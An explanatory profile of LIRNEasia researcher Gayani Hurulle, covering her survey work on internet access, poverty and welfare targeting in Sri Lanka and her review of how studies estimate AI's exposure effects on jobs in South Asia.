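# Gayani Hurulle on digital policy and AI in South Asia

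## Gayani Hurulle's career and the sources for her views

Gayani Hurulle is a Senior Research Manager at LIRNEasia, a Colombo think tank that describes itself as pro-poor and pro-market and studies digital and infrastructure policy in Asia and the Pacific. Her work covers the overlap between digital technology, economic development and public policy, and she leads the think tank's research on poverty and social protection (state support such as cash assistance, pensions and social insurance). According to her LIRNEasia biography, she has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of London and a master's in public policy from the National University of Singapore. She has worked on countries including Sri Lanka, the Maldives, Myanmar, India and Nepal.

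She also consults for the Asian Development Bank, and previously consulted for the World Bank, Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Infrastructure and Information Technology, and the professional services firm EY. While working with the World Bank, she was helping to develop a national social protection policy for Sri Lanka, according to an older LIRNEasia biography, *Gayani Hurulle*. She has therefore advised some of the bodies that design or pay for the kind of programme she studies.

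Her main fields are poverty and social protection, digital access, digital taxation, and cross-border data flows (the movement of data from the country where it originates to another that stores or processes it). AI does not appear in her current biography. Most of her work on AI concerns jobs and dates from 2026. The 2026 work consists of a policy note and a talk in February on how researchers estimate AI's effect on occupations, a presentation to a business audience in June, and a panel she moderated in September. Her closest earlier work is a 2023 draft paper that covers the use of phone records, satellite images, and other sources to identify who is poor.

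In *Policy Influence in Crisis*, Galpaya, Hurulle and Gunawardana describe how LIRNEasia came late to studying poverty. When Sri Lanka's economy collapsed in 2022, parties across the political spectrum agreed on little except the need for cash transfers to the poor. LIRNEasia had never studied social protection in detail, but its 2021 survey about life under lockdown included a few questions on government payments, and the answers were the most recent data anyone had. In August 2022, Hurulle presented the think tank's work on the subject at a reform conference that the Advocata Institute, another Sri Lankan think tank, held for politicians and others, and then in a 45-minute television interview. A much larger survey, designed around welfare payments, followed within months.

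### LIRNEasia and FutureWORKS Asia

Rohan Samarajiva founded LIRNEasia in 2004 and still chairs its board. It is a non-profit company under Sri Lankan law, according to LIRNEasia's *Board Archive*. Its staff page, *Our People*, lists fifteen people in the Colombo office and more than 30 outside researchers and consultants.

LIRNEasia's *What we do* defines "pro-poor, pro-market" as favouring decentralised innovation, including through competitive markets, as a way to improve poor people's lives. Galpaya and colleagues give the example of number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they change operator. Many countries were pushing for it, but LIRNEasia's researchers found that the poorest users cared more about lower prices and already avoided the cost of calling other networks by carrying several SIM cards. The think tank therefore argued that regulators should license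 more competitors first.

As the example suggests, LIRNEasia aims to change policy as well as study it. Its staff do research, take the results to officials and the press, and train policymakers. Galpaya and colleagues add that annual staff reviews reward researchers who use their work to build the organisation's brand and influence policy. Op-eds and television appearances are therefore part of Hurulle's job, which gives readers some reason to consider her recommendations separately from her measurements. At least once she also did policy work outside her job, when she and Samarajiva volunteered to analyse a proposed cross-party reform programme for a group called the National Movement for Social Justice.

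Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, provided most of the funding for the work discussed here. IDRC grants paid for Hurulle's 2026 note on AI and her 2023 draft on poverty data. Another IDRC grant covered all of the effort to publicise the research that Galpaya and colleagues describe, and most of the research itself, though not the 2018 national surveys. LIRNEasia's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) for Samarajiva, which he revised in January 2026, also lists the Ford Foundation and the World Bank as LIRNEasia's funders and puts its turnover at about USD 1 million a year. The publications carry the usual notice that their views are not necessarily IDRC's. IDRC's influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects than in any finding.

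One example is FutureWORKS Asia, the setting for Hurulle's February work on AI. LIRNEasia leads this research network on the future of work, and IDRC funds it. It has sister hubs in Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America. IDRC's *FutureWORKS Asia research hub* lists a budget of 1,714,200 Canadian dollars over 60 months for research on skills and labour policy in poorer countries, with an emphasis on women, young people and vulnerable groups. When LIRNEasia (2024) announced that it would run the hub, it planned to award more than 12 grants in five years. By August 2026 it had supported 11 institutions and 12 projects, according to LIRNEasia's *FutureWORKS Asia Network Meeting 2026* (2026).

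Few of those projects are about AI as such. LIRNEasia's published list includes a retraining scheme for Vietnamese workers over 40 whose jobs AI is changing, and a plan for insuring platform workers in Bangladesh, who get driving or delivery jobs through an app. Other teams study heat stress in garment factories, or the care of children and old people in Sri Lanka. The grantees produced these findings. Hurulle's documented part in the network is her own research and talks, and a seat at an August 2025 policy roundtable. LIRNEasia's *FutureWorks Asia* lists her among the regional experts at the roundtable but doesn't report anything she said.

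### Surveys, reviews and policy argument

Hurulle's record rests on three kinds of evidence: surveys, a review of other researchers' methods, and policy argument in op-eds and talks.

Hurulle's work on poverty and internet access relies mainly on surveys. Many are nationally representative, meaning that researchers draw and weight the sample so that they can extend its results to a country's whole population. In *Data for Poverty Measurement*, Hurulle, Bamaramannage and Galpaya (2023) compare this kind of survey with censuses and targeted surveys. A census covers everybody, so it has no sampling error, but it costs so much that developing countries often hold one only every ten years. A targeted survey covers a particular group, such as benefit applicants, and describes that group well but the rest of the country badly. A nationally representative survey costs less than a census and can collect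 more detail on income and spending, though governments do not always hold it more often. Kenya, for example, let ten years pass between two rounds of its household budget survey.

Sampling introduces an error that shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin around an estimated share p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). LIRNEasia's survey of August 2022 to March 2023 had a sample of 10,000. If 30% of a simple random sample of that size is poor, the true figure is probably within 0.9 percentage points of 30%; with a sample of 100, the margin is 9 points. National surveys usually pick villages or neighbourhoods first and then households, which tends to widen the margin somewhat. A larger sample does not reduce other errors, such as those that arise when a respondent understates her income or a household refuses to answer.

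Surveys of phone and internet use also become outdated quickly. In 2020 LIRNEasia used its 2018 figures to warn that online schooling would leave many children out. Galpaya and colleagues acknowledge that these data were no longer up to date, but defend using them on the ground that nobody had anything newer.

Interviews and diaries can reveal obstacles that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire and explain how people get round them, but they cannot supply percentages for a country. In May 2018 Hurulle and her colleagues interviewed 101 people in Myanmar with visual, hearing or physical disabilities about their use of technology, a project that LIRNEasia describes as its first systematic look at the subject. The researchers did not choose these people to represent all disabled people in Myanmar, so the share of them who owned a smartphone, for example, would not be a reliable estimate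 of the national share. During the strictest Sri Lankan lockdown, researchers who could not travel had 20 families keep electronic diaries of how they got food and other essentials. LIRNEasia often combines qualitative work with surveys. Alongside the 10,000-sample survey, it ran a qualitative study in 12 districts on how welfare offices work and what recipients think of them.

Her main work on AI is a review and involves no survey. *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026) reviews how other researchers estimate AI exposure, meaning how far AI could perform or assist the tasks of an occupation, but does not produce its own estimate. A review like this can show that a headline figure depends on American job descriptions or on which language model did the scoring. It does not provide a replacement figure, and a government cannot use it to predict how many jobs will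 be lost. The 2023 paper on poverty data is also largely a review, so the method was not new to her.

Policy argument is the least tied to evidence of the three, because it combines facts with a judgement about what matters. In August 2022 the head of Sri Lanka's Department of Samurdhi, which ran the main welfare programme of the time, ordered Samurdhi banks to distribute benefits for old people, disabled people and kidney patients, who had previously collected them from post offices, state banks and local government offices. Hurulle objected in the *Daily FT*, a Sri Lankan business newspaper, that the change did not put citizens first. A survey could establish how far recipients live from each kind of office, but her objection also depended on a judgement that their convenience should outweigh a simpler system for the department. One article often combines survey findings with policy argument.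 Her October 2024 piece in the *Daily Mirror*, another Sri Lankan newspaper, uses a poverty rate from the 2023 survey to argue for stronger social protection, and a reader could accept the figure but dispute the argument.

### Whose opinion each source records

Hurulle's signed op-eds and first-person posts are the surest guide to her views. The posts that LIRNEasia lists under her name include several of both. A post under her name does not necessarily give her own views, because staff also use posts to report on each other's work. One of hers, from May 2022, is about a webinar at which the LIRNEasia speakers were Samarajiva and Helani Galpaya, the chief executive.

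Nearly all her longer papers have co-authors, so their conclusions are joint. These include the AI note, which she wrote with Rojie Ekanayake, and the poverty data paper, a numbered draft that she and her co-authors opened for comments. The views in *Policy Influence in Crisis* are even harder to attribute to her alone, because Galpaya is the first author, "we" usually means LIRNEasia, and Hurulle appears in the third person as "the Senior Research Manager". Galpaya and colleagues are also judging their own employer's success, though they concede that they cannot draw a causal link between their campaigning on remote schooling and what the government and schools then did.

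Summaries by LIRNEasia staff need more care. Ekanayake (2026), in *Measuring AI exposure in the labour market*, reports on a session at which Hurulle spoke first and Ali Abboud of the American University of Beirut second. Some points are clearly attributed to a speaker, but others are not. Hurulle said that definitions of AI had changed a good deal across the literature, and Abboud called helping workers and replacing them two sides of the same coin. However, when Ekanayake writes that studies relying on human experts may have been too enthusiastic about how readily workplaces would adopt AI, she could be paraphrasing Hurulle or making her own comment. In a note they signed together that month, the two women warn that actual adoption may differ from technical exposure, but they do not say that human experts overstated it. It is therefore safer to attribute the remark to Ekanayake.

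LIRNEasia's *Gayani Hurulle Archives* also gathers third-person accounts of her press interviews, including those with the business magazine *Echelon* and the broadcaster Yarl TV. Direct quotations in these accounts, such as the one in the *Echelon* account about people's ability to do basic tasks online, are good evidence of her views, while the paraphrases are somewhat weaker evidence.

Hurulle both moderated and presented at a June 2026 session for the UN Global Compact Network Sri Lanka, a business group, so not everything reported from it reflects her views. Her own statements are available secondhand from LIRNEasia (2026), which reports that she told the audience that worries about technology and jobs go back a long way, and that researchers expect AI to affect women and young people disproportionately. In polls during the session, participants most often named greater efficiency as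 AI's effect on their workplaces. The event was for business leaders and sustainability specialists, so the poll results are weak evidence about Sri Lankan workers in general.

Hurulle moderated a panel at the Internet Governance Forum Sri Lanka on 23 September 2026. The panellists were the top civil servant at the Ministry of Digital Economy, the chairman of a finance company, the head of an IT firm and a regional manager from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. Ameresekere (2026), in *LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Gayani Hurulle at the Internet Governance Forum*, lists what they discussed, including proposed changes to labour law and AI's effect on IT and outsourced business services. Hurulle's questions may hint at what she finds important, but the panellists gave the answers, and Ameresekere reports none of Hurulle's opinions on these topics.

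Hurulle also cannot be credited with the arguments in LIRNEasia's *Digital Transformation, AI, and Platform Work* (2026), an unsigned account of a session that LIRNEasia and the International Labour Organization held in Bangkok that June. *Digital Transformation, AI, and Platform Work* suggests that AI's greatest risk for Asia may be wider inequality between workers, firms and countries rather than mass unemployment, but it does not attribute this or any other point to a named speaker.

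## Surveys of internet access, poverty and benefit delivery

### Remote schooling and internet access

When COVID-19 closed schools, LIRNEasia used household surveys to find out how many children still received some kind of teaching. Hurulle reported in its *Education during COVID-19 induced school closures* (2022) that 63% of Sri Lankan primary and secondary students had access to online education. Using a different measure, she reported in LIRNEasia's *Education, or lack there-of during a pandemic* (2021) that only 20% of enrolled Indian children aged 5 to 18 received remote education.

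*Relationships between ICTs and primary & secondary education during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Galpaya, Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2023), a draft that Hurulle co-wrote, describes a survey in which interviewers asked Sri Lankan parents whether they had received any of a list of education services for their child between March and July 2020. The services ranged from live online lessons to worksheets that teachers sent to the house. 85% had received at least one. 63% had received at least some of it online, which could mean just notes in a WhatsApp group, and 22% had received only offline material.

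LIRNEasia ran the Indian survey with ICRIER, an economic policy think tank in New Delhi, and covered every state except Kerala. The survey's 20% figure includes children who got any remote education, so the comparable Sri Lankan figure is 85%, not 63%.

| | Sri Lanka | India |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | March–October 2021 | March–September 2021 |
| Households in sample | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Any remote education | 85% | 20% |
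| Live online lessons | 50% | 11% |
| Any remote education, among children with internet at home | 90% | 31% |

Even this comparison is rough. The Sri Lankan question covered five months of 2020, while LIRNEasia's *80% of children left without access to education during school closures* (2021) gives neither the dates of the Indian closures nor the wording of the question. Sri Lankan parents also had to remember events from eight to nineteen months earlier. Still, differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap of 65 percentage points.

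In both India and Sri Lanka, children with an internet connection at home had better access to schooling. Yet 69% of connected Indian children received no education, so the lack of a connection cannot have been the only problem. Parents whose children did get lessons complained that schools were unprepared to teach online. In Sri Lanka, 67% of children without a connection received some education, often on paper. Rural children were less likely than urban children to study online, but also less likely to receive no education at all.

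In their draft, Galpaya and colleagues also estimate that a connection multiplied the odds of receiving remote education by about 3.4, after adjusting for social class, location, devices and other factors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, but the researchers sometimes treat them as probabilities. Before adjustment, connected children had odds of 90 to 10 and unconnected children 67 to 33, a ratio of more than four, but connected children were only about 1.3 times as likely to receive any remote education.

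Neither survey tested what children learned. LIRNEasia's *Access to education during the first lockdown was high* (2021) reported that 58% of households in Sri Lanka were dissatisfied with remote education. Hurulle cautioned that the data could not show how often unconnected children studied or how good the teaching was. She concluded that every home would need a connection if the authorities wanted to rely on digital learning. For India, she put more emphasis on bringing dropouts back to school, giving children time to catch up and spending more on education.

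Hurulle's study of disabled people in Myanmar used interviews instead of a survey. LIRNEasia began the study after participants in its training courses for disabled people's organisations and members of parliament asked for research on disability. Hurulle, Dilshan Fernando and Galpaya published the report in August 2018.

All these results are now old. LIRNEasia's *Internet use in Sri Lanka has grown due to pandemic* (2021) put internet use at 44% of people aged 15 and over, and Hurulle was still using that survey, along with one from 2017–18, at a workshop for Asian officials in June 2025. The Department of Census and Statistics' *Computer Literacy Statistics 2025* (2025) has newer data from 12,500 households. In the first half of 2025, 60.4% of people aged 5 to 69 had used the internet in the previous year, up from 51.2% in 2023. The department's age range differs from LIRNEasia's, so the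 rise from 44% to 60.4% does not precisely measure growth.

The remaining gaps matter for any plan to put welfare online. Only 45.6% of people in the estate sector (the plantation communities) had used the internet, compared with 71.9% in towns, and only 21.5% of people in their sixties had. The department also counts 70.8% of people as digitally literate, but it tests whether someone can use a computer, tablet or smartphone unaided, so a person could pass and still be unable to complete a benefit application.

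### Poverty after the 2022 crisis

LIRNEasia's *Social Safety Nets and the State of Poverty in Sri Lanka* (2023) presents the results of the 10,000-household survey of 2022–23. It reports that 31% of the population, or 7 million people, were poor, meaning their households spent less than the national poverty line of LKR 13,777 per person per month. The poverty rate was 51% in the estate sector and 18% in urban areas, where it had tripled since 2019.

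Many families had cut back on food or sold possessions. In the week before the interview, 47% of households had reduced portions and 33% had eaten fewer meals. Half had spent savings in the previous month. At the launch in June 2023, Hurulle called for adequate spending on welfare and said, according to The Sunday Times, that some families had put one child's education ahead of another's.

Her best-known figure is that 4 million people fell into poverty after 2019. LIRNEasia calculated it by subtracting the 3 million poor people in the government's 2019 household survey from the 7 million in its own. Because researchers did not follow the same people over time, the figure is a net change between two samples, and if some families escaped poverty in those years, more than 4 million people fell into it. The two surveys may also have recorded spending differently, and a family looks poorer when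 a questionnaire misses part of what it consumes. A large rise in poverty is still plausible, since the poverty line almost doubled in rupees as prices soared.

In a 2024 article published by LIRNEasia, Hurulle reported that 28% of Sri Lanka's 8.3 million workers were poor, barely below the rate for the whole population. The rate among private sector employees was 29%. She used these numbers to argue that social protection should cover workers as well as people who cannot work.

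More recent estimates are lower. In *Accessing Aswesuma*, Hülsen, Klas and colleagues (2025) found 17.9% of households below the poverty line, using a survey of 6,850 households that the International Food Policy Research Institute and a partner ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They warn that their figure is not fully comparable with the official one for 2019, or with a World Bank simulation that put poverty at 25% in 2024. Their figure is also a share of households, whereas LIRNEasia's 31% is a share of people. The 31% is therefore best read as an estimate for the worst of the crisis. The Department of Census and Statistics plans to publish official poverty indicators for 2025 on 31 December 2026.

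### The deprivation score and household spending

LIRNEasia's survey found that only 40% of the families receiving Samurdhi were poor, and that 4% of the richest tenth of households received it. Officials had wide discretion over who qualified. One man in Polonnaruwa told interviewers that he got onto the list only after he began attending the ruling party's election meetings.

In 2023 the government replaced Samurdhi with Aswesuma, which selects families by a formula. Enumerators visit each applicant and collect data on 22 indicators covering education, health, housing, assets, income and family structure. The government combines these into a deprivation score, publishes a draft list of recipients, hears appeals and then pays those on the final list. At launch, it planned to pay 2 million families monthly grants ranging from LKR 2,500 for the "transitional" group to LKR 15,000 for the severely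 poor.

LIRNEasia calculated the score for the families in its survey and identified the 2 million that the formula would rank as most deprived. About 53% of poor families were among them. The other 47%, some 940,000 families, would have missed out, while about 936,000 families above the poverty line would have been given places. Because there were as many places as poor families, each place given to a family above the line would have left a poor family without one.

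The formula was still an improvement on Samurdhi, which had reached about a third of poor families, and on a lottery for 2 million places, which would have reached about 29%.

In *Relationship between monetary poverty and multidimensional social assistance eligibility criteria*, a draft paper from August 2023, Hurulle, Amarasinghe and colleagues compared the score with consumption spending per person, the basis of the national poverty line. They found a positive but "weak to moderate" relationship. More deprived households tended to be poorer, but the score did not reliably show how poor a particular household was. The weak result is more striking because spending and income per person are themselves two of the 22 indicators, which should strengthen the relationship.

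An invented example shows how a poor household can fail to qualify. Suppose each indicator is worth one point and a family needs eight points for a grant (the real formula is different). A driver in a Colombo suburb loses most of his work, and his family of four now spends LKR 48,000 a month, or 12,000 per person, which is below the poverty line of 13,777. The family gets five points, for low spending, low income, and having no dry farmland, no paddy land and no livestock. It gets none for its brick walls, tiled roof, piped water or the parents' schooling, so it does not qualify for a grant.

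A second invented family of four spends 60,000 a month, or 15,000 each, which puts it above the line. It lives in one room with an earth floor and no electricity or toilet. The parents left school early, and the grandmother is chronically ill. The family has eleven points, so it qualifies.

LIRNEasia's slides count families like the second one as errors because they spend more than the poverty line. But a programme could reasonably aim to help people with lasting disadvantages, even if their spending is slightly above the line this month, so a weak link between score and spending does not settle which measure is better. The case for measuring spending is strongest after a sudden shock such as the 2022 crisis, because losing a job soon cuts what a family can buy but does not immediately change its roof or the parents' education. LIRNEasia therefore urged the government to reconsider its definition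 of poverty to include the newly poor, and to use what it learned from appeals to improve the criteria.

A formula also depends on honest answers. One enumerator described a family that said the vehicle outside was a neighbour's, until a local official confirmed it was theirs. Another applicant threatened to hit an enumerator with a pole if his family did not get benefits. *An Empirical Assessment on Appropriateness of Alternative Poverty Measurements* (2023), which cites the draft by Hurulle and colleagues, adds that inexperienced enumerators made data entry errors.

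Hülsen and colleagues found that 47.2% of poor households were receiving Aswesuma in late 2024 and early 2025, close to the 53% in LIRNEasia's simulation. The simulation assumed that every family applied and that the government filled every place. In practice, some poor families had not registered and the programme had not reached its planned size, so the match does not prove that the formula caused all the gaps in coverage.

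### Registering and paying people digitally

Hurulle began making proposals on benefit delivery during the crisis. In her 2022 talk *Resetting Samurdhi*, she proposed a single database of beneficiaries to replace the inconsistent lists kept by different ministries. She also wanted better proxy means testing, which estimates a family's living standard from things an official can observe, such as its housing. On television that August, she raised the possibility of paying benefits through bank accounts and mobile phones.

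Hurulle objected to the Samurdhi bank order weeks later, when LIRNEasia's survey had barely begun. The results partly supported her. Samurdhi recipients spent an average of four hours collecting a payment, including two and a half hours waiting at the bank. The median was 2 hours 18 minutes, so some very long trips pulled up the average. Interviewees blamed absent officers, paper ledgers and poor communication. But the published results do not give waiting times at the post offices and state banks that elderly and disabled people had been using, so they do not show whether the order made collection slower.

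LIRNEasia proposed instead letting people collect benefits at any regulated bank. Sri Lanka had about 1,050 Samurdhi banks but more than 4,000 branches of regulated banks, so the change would probably have reduced travel and queues. The government was already moving this way, with a plan to pay Aswesuma benefits into bank accounts.

Access to accounts was the weak point, since only 60% of poor adults had an account at a regulated bank. Including Samurdhi banks raised the figure to 71%. The gap matters less for a family grant, which needs only one account per family, than for an allowance for an elderly or disabled person, which may need an account in that person's name. LIRNEasia therefore also recommended fixing the Samurdhi banks' inefficiencies.

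LIRNEasia proposed letting people register for benefits online or by text message as well as on paper. It found that 92% of poor households had a mobile phone but only 32% of poor adults had ever used the internet, so text messages would be more inclusive than online forms. South Africa had used text messages for benefit applications during the pandemic. Phones would not remove every barrier, because some estate workers told interviewers they had heard they were ineligible, and others had stopped believing the government would ever help them. LIRNEasia wanted registration to stay open and officials to look for applicants outside their own circles.

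It also proposed checking applicants' answers against other government databases, such as vehicle registrations. This could catch a family hiding a vehicle without another visit, but it could also wrongly exclude someone who had sold a vehicle and never updated the record. The checks would therefore depend on the appeals process that LIRNEasia wanted to strengthen.

More recently, LIRNEasia and the World Bank held a session at a national conference on social protection about improving the Integrated Welfare Management System, the government's main platform for managing social assistance. LIRNEasia lists an account of the session among Hurulle's posts, but the summary gives only the session's subject, not any specific changes she proposed. No public statement by Hurulle on Sri Lanka's digital identity project was found.

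### Social insurance for platform workers

Cash grants help people who are already poor, while social insurance is meant to keep workers from becoming poor when they retire, fall ill or lose their income. Social insurance usually relies on regular contributions. In Sri Lanka, the main schemes for private sector workers are the Employees' Provident Fund (EPF), which requires employers to contribute, and the Employees' Trust Fund (ETF).

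Hurulle, Samarajiva and their colleague Tharaka Amarasinghe raised this subject with a government committee on social protection for workers on 4 January 2024. They pointed out that the two funds had only 2.6 million active files for about 4 million private sector employees. Some of the remaining 1.4 million may have belonged to company schemes, but many probably had no retirement savings of this kind.

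Sri Lankan law treats app-based drivers and couriers as self-employed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sri Lanka gig economy drivers and delivery workers fight for fair wages* (2024), so rules on minimum wages and social protection do not cover them. Better enforcement of the Employees' Provident Fund (EPF) would not help these workers because they have no legal employer.

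Hurulle told the committee that the number of people selling goods or services through platforms grew fivefold between 2018 and 2021. The figure includes online sellers and people doing small digital tasks as well as drivers, so the number of drivers may not have grown fivefold. The period also overlaps with the pandemic, when many people moved their trade online.

She asked the committee to include platform workers in the proposed scheme and showed it measures that other countries had taken, but she does not say in her article which model she preferred. For existing funds, she recommended making it cheaper for employers to process payments, investing the funds' money for higher returns and considering tax incentives for saving. She also warned that strict enforcement could lead employers to let go of workers without fixed-term contracts.

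The government's 2025 National Social Protection Strategy discusses gig workers at length and aims to extend coverage to them, according to CSF Asia (2026). CSF Asia also puts informal employment at 56.9% of all jobs, so platform workers are a small part of the gap in coverage.

The harder question is who should pay. Under a shared scheme, the worker and the platform would each contribute, much as employees and employers do now. Platform companies commonly object that if they pay into a driver's pension, a court may be more likely to treat them as the driver's employer and hold them to rules on wages, hours and dismissal. Hurulle's article does not address this. Lawmakers could answer this objection by requiring platforms to contribute for everyone who works through them and stating that the payments do not affect employment status. That would weaken the companies' legal argument, but they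 would still have to pay and might pass the cost on to drivers or customers. Drivers who want the full rights of employees might also oppose the compromise, because it would give them insurance but leave them self-employed.

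## Her review of how AI's effect on jobs is estimated

In their February 2026 policy note, Hurulle and Ekanayake examine the studies behind headlines about how many jobs AI will affect. The note covers only forward-looking studies, not studies of changes that have already occurred in hiring or wages. It starts with earlier estimates: in 2017 Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could take over a substantial share of American occupations, and others made similar estimates for Asia. The actual effects on jobs were more uneven than these estimates suggested. Hurulle and Ekanayake argue that the results depend heavily on researchers' choice of task data, rating method and AI version, and that borrowed task data are a particular problem in poorer countries.

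### How researchers build an exposure estimate

Researchers begin with a list of the tasks that make up an occupation, and then rate how far AI could help with each one. A common test, from a paper by Eloundou and colleagues, asks whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. Next they average the ratings into a score for the occupation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a version that weights each task by the share of working time it takes:

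exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × rating)

If an occupation's three tasks take 50%, 30% and 20% of the week, and AI passes the test on the first and third, the occupation scores 70%. That does not mean AI will take over 70% of the job. Finally, researchers match the scores to a country's labour force survey and count the workers in occupations above a cut-off score.

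An average also leaves out how tasks depend on each other. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same score may fare differently if one has a bottleneck. A surveyor who can now write a report in minutes still has to visit each site, so the visits limit how many reports she can finish.

### Task data

Most of the influential studies take their lists of job tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Few other countries have anything as detailed, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), so researchers have applied the American lists to India, South Africa and most of South Asia. The main alternatives are ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, and a Polish database that the International Labour Organization (ILO) used for its 2025 exposure index. Hurulle and Ekanayake compare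 how the three classify an orthopaedic surgeon.

| | Occupations | Tasks | Average tasks per occupation | Category for an orthopaedic surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET | about 900 | about 19,000 | 21 | Orthopaedic surgeons |
| ISCO-08 | 436 | 3,123 | 7 | Specialist medical practitioners |
| Polish data | about 2,500 | 29,753 | 12 | Specialists in general surgery |

ISCO-08 gives orthopaedic surgeons the same task list, and therefore the same score, as specialists who never operate. But most national statistical offices use ISCO-08 categories, so scores based on them are easy to match to a labour force survey. The Polish data have the most tasks in total but fewer per occupation than O*NET. The ILO's researchers defend the choice of Poland by saying that its economy has features of both richer and poorer countries.

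Hurulle and Ekanayake are most concerned that people with the same job title may do different work in different countries, a problem that more detail would not solve. They ask whether an American paediatrician's tasks resemble those of a paediatrician in a developing Asian country, who may have more patients and fewer resources. To see how much this could matter, suppose paediatricians in two countries have the same four tasks and access to the same AI, but divide their week differently.

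| Task | Could AI halve the time? | Share of week, richer country | Share of week, poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes, letters and insurance forms | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Checking test results and guidelines | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| Examining and treating children | No | 35% | 60% |
| Talking with parents | No | 15% | 20% |
| **Exposure** | | **50%** | **20%** |

A researcher who used the richer country's task list for both countries would give the poorer country's paediatricians a score of 50% instead of 20%. With a cut-off of 40%, the researcher would wrongly count all of them as exposed.

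Newer sources of task data have their own gaps. Online job advertisements are current, but they over-represent formal, white-collar work. Researchers can also ask a language model to write a task list for a particular country, but the quality of the list depends on the model's training data on that country.

### Ratings and time

Early studies relied on human judges. Felten and colleagues first asked computer science PhD students how AI abilities related to occupations, and later used a crowdsourcing platform. Most newer studies combine ratings from people and a language model, and a few use models alone.

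On how estimates differ between models, Hurulle and Ekanayake rely on the first version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), by Dominski and Lee, who revised it with Boes in November 2026. Dominski and Lee used the same prompt to ask GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason about the extent to which generative AI could do a task, give a percentage and state their confidence. They then ranked occupations by how much their exposure had risen between the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late 2023. The increases were generally slightly larger in Claude's estimates. Writers and analysts were near the top of both lists, but interior designers were in the top 40 only on Claude's.

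This modest disagreement matters most for occupations near a cut-off. In the revised paper, Dominski and colleagues average the ratings of models from three companies, so the score depends less on any one of them. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, such as being less accurate about Sri Lankan offices than American ones. Human judges are not a neutral standard either, since a computer science student may know what AI can do but not how a paediatrician spends the day.

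Scores also go out of date. Dominski and Lee estimate that a customer service representative's exposure rose from about 50% with the language models of late 2022 to about 80% two years later. The person's tasks were the same, so the rise reflects only changes in the AI. The 80% figure is now out of date too, because it predates the spread of AI agents, which can carry out long series of steps on their own. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of agents at work to January 2026. Many studies from before 2022 also defined AI by abilities such as playing strategy games and recognising images, so their scores partly measure a different technology.

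### The estimates for Sri Lanka and South Asia

Sri Lanka's best-known estimate comes from the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS) in Colombo. In *Occupational exposure to GenAI in SL*, Arunatilake and Vithanage (2025) matched the ILO's scores to Sri Lanka's 2023 Labour Force Survey and found that 1.83 million workers, or 22.8% of those employed, were in jobs with some exposure to generative AI.

All three of the note's doubts apply. The tasks are Polish. According to *The Jagged Global Economy*, 1,640 workers rated 2,861 of the 29,753 tasks, experts reviewed their answers, and a model trained on the results predicted the rest. More than 90% of the scores are therefore predictions. The scores also date from before agents came into wide use. Arunatilake and Vithanage call their analysis "merely indicative".

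The total also combines different levels of exposure. The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four levels, and only about 187,000 Sri Lankans are in the highest and 142,000 in the next, together about 4% of all workers. The other 1.5 million have lower exposure. Arunatilake and Vithanage add that only 26.3% of exposed workers are digitally literate and have digital facilities at work, or about 6% of all workers.

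Public debate sometimes left out these qualifications. The headline of a January 2026 newspaper article by Aliasger, *AI to threaten 22.8 percent of employed people in Sri Lanka*, presented exposure as a threat. That June the labour minister quoted the figure at the International Labour Conference in Geneva, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka faces AI shake-up as 22.8% of jobs exposed*. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber explain in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that exposure is not the same as job loss, because AI may make a worker more productive, automate some of her tasks, or both.

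The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* gives an almost identical figure for the region but measures something else. It estimates that 22% of South Asian jobs are exposed to AI, with the highest rates in Sri Lanka and Bhutan. It counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median for all occupations, so about half of occupations are exposed by definition, however capable AI is. If AI improved equally at every task, the 22% would not change, so the figure is useful for comparing countries but not for tracking AI's progress.

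The World Bank then divides the 22% into two groups. About 15% of jobs, such as those of doctors and teachers, are "complementary", meaning people are likely to remain essential. The other 7%, including call centre agents and secretaries, are at greater risk of automation. This split is more useful to a planner than a single total. But Hurulle and Ekanayake's comparison of sources shows that the method for identifying complementary jobs also draws on O*NET, so the calculation uses American job descriptions twice.

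In its October 2025 *South Asia Development Update*, the World Bank (2025) estimates that generative AI has already reduced monthly job listings by about 20% for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and least complementary to it. Listings for exposed jobs that are highly complementary to AI did not fall. However, close to 90% of South Asian workers are in informal jobs, which employers rarely advertise online.

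### How much work differs between countries

Hurulle and Ekanayake raise the question of how work differs under the same job title, but they do not measure those differences. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park had already done so. Their Asian Development Bank paper, *Workers’ Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (2026), estimates exposure in 108 countries using data on what workers actually do. The note does not cite their work, although an earlier version, *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (2025), was available four months before the note.

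Lewandowski and colleagues used surveys from 53 countries that ask people how often they do things such as writing emails, calculating prices or doing physical work for long periods. They used American data to estimate how the answers relate to abilities that earlier researchers had scored for AI exposure, and applied the same formula to workers elsewhere. For American occupations, the results closely matched the older O*NET-based index, with a correlation of 0.91.

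When Lewandowski and colleagues applied American exposure scores to every country, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the US average. The standard deviation here measures how widely scores vary among American workers. When they used each country's own task data, the gap widened to 0.8 standard deviations. Differences in tasks within occupations accounted for 78% of the variation between countries' averages, far more than differences in the mix of occupations. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

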